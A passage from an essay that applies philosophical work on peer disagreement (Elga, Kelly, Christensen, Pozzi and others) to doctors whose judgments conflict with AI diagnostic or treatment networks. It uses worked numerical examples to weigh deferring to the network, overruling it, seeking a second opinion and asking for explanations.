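Kelly's view seems right about what the evidence supports, but it is hard to use during a dispute because, as Kelly accepts, a doctor who has misread the results may feel just as certain as one who has read them correctly. Doctors who disagree should therefore go back to the results instead of only comparing conclusions. Kelly's view is still disputed, and *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues in reply that something close to equal weight must be correct.

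### Deciding how much to trust each side

Elga's full rule also covers people who are not equals. Once you learn that someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident of being right as you would have been beforehand, if asked about a disagreement of that kind. "Beforehand" means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. If you know that your friend thinks badly in hot weather, you might expect to be right in 80% of your disagreements on hot days. When one arises, you should be 80% confident that you are right.

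Track records can supply these figures. If the expert misreads 10% of scans and the network misreads 5%, with independent errors, they disagree on 140 of 1,000 scans, and the expert is right on 45 of those. Before looking at a scan, the expert should therefore expect to be right in about 32% of disagreements. If nothing about a disagreement is unusual, Elga's rule keeps the figure at 32% afterward.

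The chance that the network is right when it disagrees with a doctor can vary greatly with the circumstances. In the worked example of breast screening, only 3% of the women flagged by the network alone had cancer, so a radiologist who had cleared one of them should stay about 97% confident that she does not have it. Even when the track record makes it clear what to believe, the radiologist still has to decide what to do, and might order another scan because a 3% chance of cancer can justify one.

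The circumstances of a disagreement can include a blurred image, a lack of sleep, how confident each side was, or the fact that nobody has tested the network on children with brittle bones. They do not include the doctor's detailed reasons for reading the scan one way, because those are what the two sides disagree about. Elga makes an exception for absurd answers. If you calculate your share of a modest dinner bill as $28 and your friend says $280, you can keep most of your confidence, because you would have expected to be right in any dispute where the other answer looked that strange. By the same rule, a doctor can dismiss a network's report of a prostate tumour in a patient who has no prostate.

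*Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) objects that, under Elga's approach, the result can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Simple averaging has this problem. Suppose two doctors put the chance of a disease at 80% and 20%, split the difference at 50%, and then get a test result that multiplies the odds by four. They end at 80%. If they both see the result first, they move to 94% and 50%, and their average is 72%. The same information has led to two different answers. (Elga himself says that his rule does not generally amount to averaging.)

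### Whether a network can be a doctor's equal

Elga's rule requires an estimate of each side's reliability that does not depend on the disputed question. He notes that real arguments often lack one. Two friends who disagree about abortion have usually disagreed about related moral questions too, so each already thinks the other is often wrong about such questions and doesn't regard the other as an equal on abortion.

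Treatment decisions can have the same problem. To find out how good the network is at recommending anticoagulants, Dr Parker would look at earlier patients with small clots and a high risk of bleeding. But nobody knows which of them should have had the drugs. A patient who took them and recovered might have recovered anyway. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that "accuracy" is a less suitable word for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses, and use "performance" instead.

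Even for a diagnosis, it is unclear in what sense a network could be a doctor's equal. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, distinguishes accuracy peers, who are equally likely to be right, from rationality peers, who are equally likely to respond rationally to the evidence. A network could match a doctor's accuracy without reasoning as a doctor does, and that would be enough for Elga's rule to apply.

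The doctor also usually has more information than the network. Mishra suggests that doctors first form a view using only the information the network has, compare that view with the network's, and then add the rest. Dr Parker could ask herself what she would recommend from the scan and the medical record alone. If she would also have chosen anticoagulants, the disagreement comes from something she learned by examining and talking to the patient, and the network's track record is no reason to ignore that. It is hard, though, to set aside what you already know about a patient.

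### Deferring, overruling or asking another doctor

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems become more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will be obliged to align their verdicts with the systems', unless something outweighs that obligation. The best argument for this is that doing otherwise would harm more patients. In the example with 140 disagreements, a doctor would be wrong 95 times if she always followed her own judgment, compared with 45 times if she always followed the network. Bjerring and Busch also warn that a doctor who follows a system nobody can explain may be unable to give patients the reasons they need to take part in the decision.

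Philosophers Grote and Berens took a more cautious view in 2020. As Pozzi and colleagues describe it, they imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a skin lesion with similar confidence. They thought the dermatologist would struggle to know how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its answer. Deferring still seemed reasonable to them, because the developers had probably trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. But using several experts removes only the errors that differ from one expert to another, so any errors they share remain.

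Pozzi and colleagues reply that people often exaggerate how well AI performs, and that deferring to it leaves out a doctor's practical experience and the patient's own account. Their point about exaggeration is now weaker, at least for diagnosis, because in Microsoft's study, published several months after their paper, the AI system diagnosed very hard cases correctly more than twice as often as generalists who could look things up. But skill at diagnosis does not make a system good at judging how much a particular patient should worry about a bleed.

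Many official documents, including the European Union's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization, take the opposite approach and require that a person be able to overrule the system. This gives someone a chance to catch the system's mistakes and makes clear who is responsible for the decision. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules do not specify when a doctor should overrule. A doctor who dislikes software could reject good advice every time and still comply with the rules.

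Overruling a machine can also cause harm. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of a 2015 roller coaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, which seriously injured five people. A member of staff had overridden a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that little research exists on similar harm in medicine. The urgent care study at Cedars-Sinai gives some reason for concern, because the judges preferred the system's advice almost twice as often as the physician's decision, though it is unclear how many physicians had seen the advice.

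Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a compromise in which a second doctor must give an opinion only if the network contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis. Two doctors can explain their reasons to each other, change their minds and share responsibility for the result, none of which they can do with a network. The rule also saves time, because the second doctor sees only the disputed cases.

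In the lung clot case, treatment must start promptly to help, so waiting for another doctor could harm the patient. The second doctor might also suggest a third treatment. More generally, the second doctor may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each doctor misreads 10% of all scans, both misread the same 8% of all scans, and the network misreads 5%, independently of the doctors. The table shows what happens on the 140 scans per 1,000 where the first doctor and the network disagree.

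| Second doctor's errors | Sides with the first doctor | Both doctors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first doctor's | 50 | 10 |
| Mostly the same as the first doctor's | 120 | 76 |

If the doctors' errors are independent, then when they agree with each other against the network, they are right about four times out of five. If they mostly make the same errors, they are wrong more often than right. The second opinion would then make the first doctor more confident in a mistake that the network had caught.

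Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, dispute the other half of the rule, that agreement doesn't require a second doctor. They argue that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, because a doctor and a network can agree for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. If disagreement requires a second doctor, then so does agreement, and the network no longer saves any time. Jongsma and Sand consider this a possible reason to reject the rule.

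Agreement between the doctor and the network proves little on its own, but agreed scans don't all need the same check as disputed ones. In the example with independent errors, the first doctor is wrong on 68% of the disputed scans and on only 5 of the 860 agreed ones, or 0.6%. Even if the doctor and the network share 40 errors, the doctor is wrong on about 4% of the agreed scans. It therefore makes sense to send every disputed scan to a second doctor, but only a random sample of the rest.

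### What the two sides disagree about

In their 2026 paper with Pozzi, Jongsma and Sand argue that deferring, overruling and asking a second doctor can each be right, but that a doctor should find out what the disagreement is about before choosing among them. They distinguish disagreements about evidence, about how much weight it deserves, and about values. The table applies these distinctions to Dr Parker's case and adds ways to make progress.

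| Source of the disagreement | Dr Parker's case | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | She has examined the patient and the network has not | Enter the missing facts, or repeat a test |
| Weight of the evidence | They differ on how serious the earlier bleeding was | Look at results from similar patients |
| Values | They differ on whether a clot or a bleed would be worse | Ask the patient |

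The patient in the example has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and worries about bleeding. If the disagreement is about values, that worry matters more than the network's track record or Dr Parker's years of practice. A second doctor could settle such a disagreement only by talking to the patient.

Pozzi and colleagues also reject the idea that either side is an authority, someone whose word is a reason to stop considering other evidence. They think Dr Parker should treat the network's recommendation as one more thing to consider. She might reconsider her plan and prescribe a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment. They present this as a way to use the network's advice without simply obeying it.

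But a compromise is not always safer. In the invented example, a full course prevents two clots and causes three bleeds per 100 patients. Suppose a short course prevents one clot and causes two bleeds. The short course is then never the best option, because giving no drugs is best if a clot is less than one and a half times as bad as a bleed, and the full course is best if a clot is worse than that. Dr Parker would need evidence that the short course works well for patients like this one, and being a compromise is not evidence of that.

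Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure should cover every kind of disagreement. Their conclusion is convincing for treatment decisions that depend on a patient's wishes, but it doesn't rule out fixed procedures in settings such as breast screening, where the same factual dispute comes up thousands of times and researchers can test whether a procedure finds more cancers.

### Advice without reasons

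Kempt and Nagel argue that a network cannot take part in a disagreement between peers because it cannot give reasons or respond to them. Some software is meant to explain a network's output by listing the features that affected it most. Kempt and Nagel reply that doctors still have to interpret the list, and will use their own assumptions to do so. They compare the network to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. In their view, the first doctor may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

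This seems to confuse responsibility with evidence. The first doctor is responsible for the decision either way, but a conflicting diagnosis from someone who is usually right is still a good reason to be less confident and examine the patient again. Christensen gives a supporting example of two people who can each tell whether an eight-digit number is prime just by looking at it. They are equally accurate, and neither can explain how they do it, but when they disagree, each should still become less confident. Kelly makes a similar point about two equally reliable thermometers that show different temperatures.

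Mishra likewise argues that doctors can use networks responsibly without explanations, and Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, suggests that rigorous testing can help meet the need for explanations. Both are probably right about factual questions on which a network has a reliable track record, such as whether a scan shows a clot.

Reasons matter more in Dr Parker's case, because without them she cannot tell what the disagreement is about. She should take the network's recommendation more seriously if it took the earlier bleeding into account, but otherwise the recommendation is a poor guide to this patient. To check, she could run the network again with the bleeding removed from the record. If the advice changes, the network was using that information. If it stays the same, the network may have ignored the bleeding or given more weight to the danger from the clot, and she would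 not know which. A language model could give her reasons, but they might not match how it arrived at the advice.

When a network gives reasons that anyone can check, its track record no longer matters. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and found it correct. They did not need to know how often the model had been wrong before or whether it was the equal of a human expert, because they could check that each step followed from the earlier ones.

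Dr Parker cannot check a treatment recommendation in this way, and even the outcome will not show which recommendation was right. If she prescribes the full dose and the patient bleeds, the drugs may still have been the better choice given what anyone knew at the time. If she prescribes nothing and the patient recovers, the patient may have been lucky.
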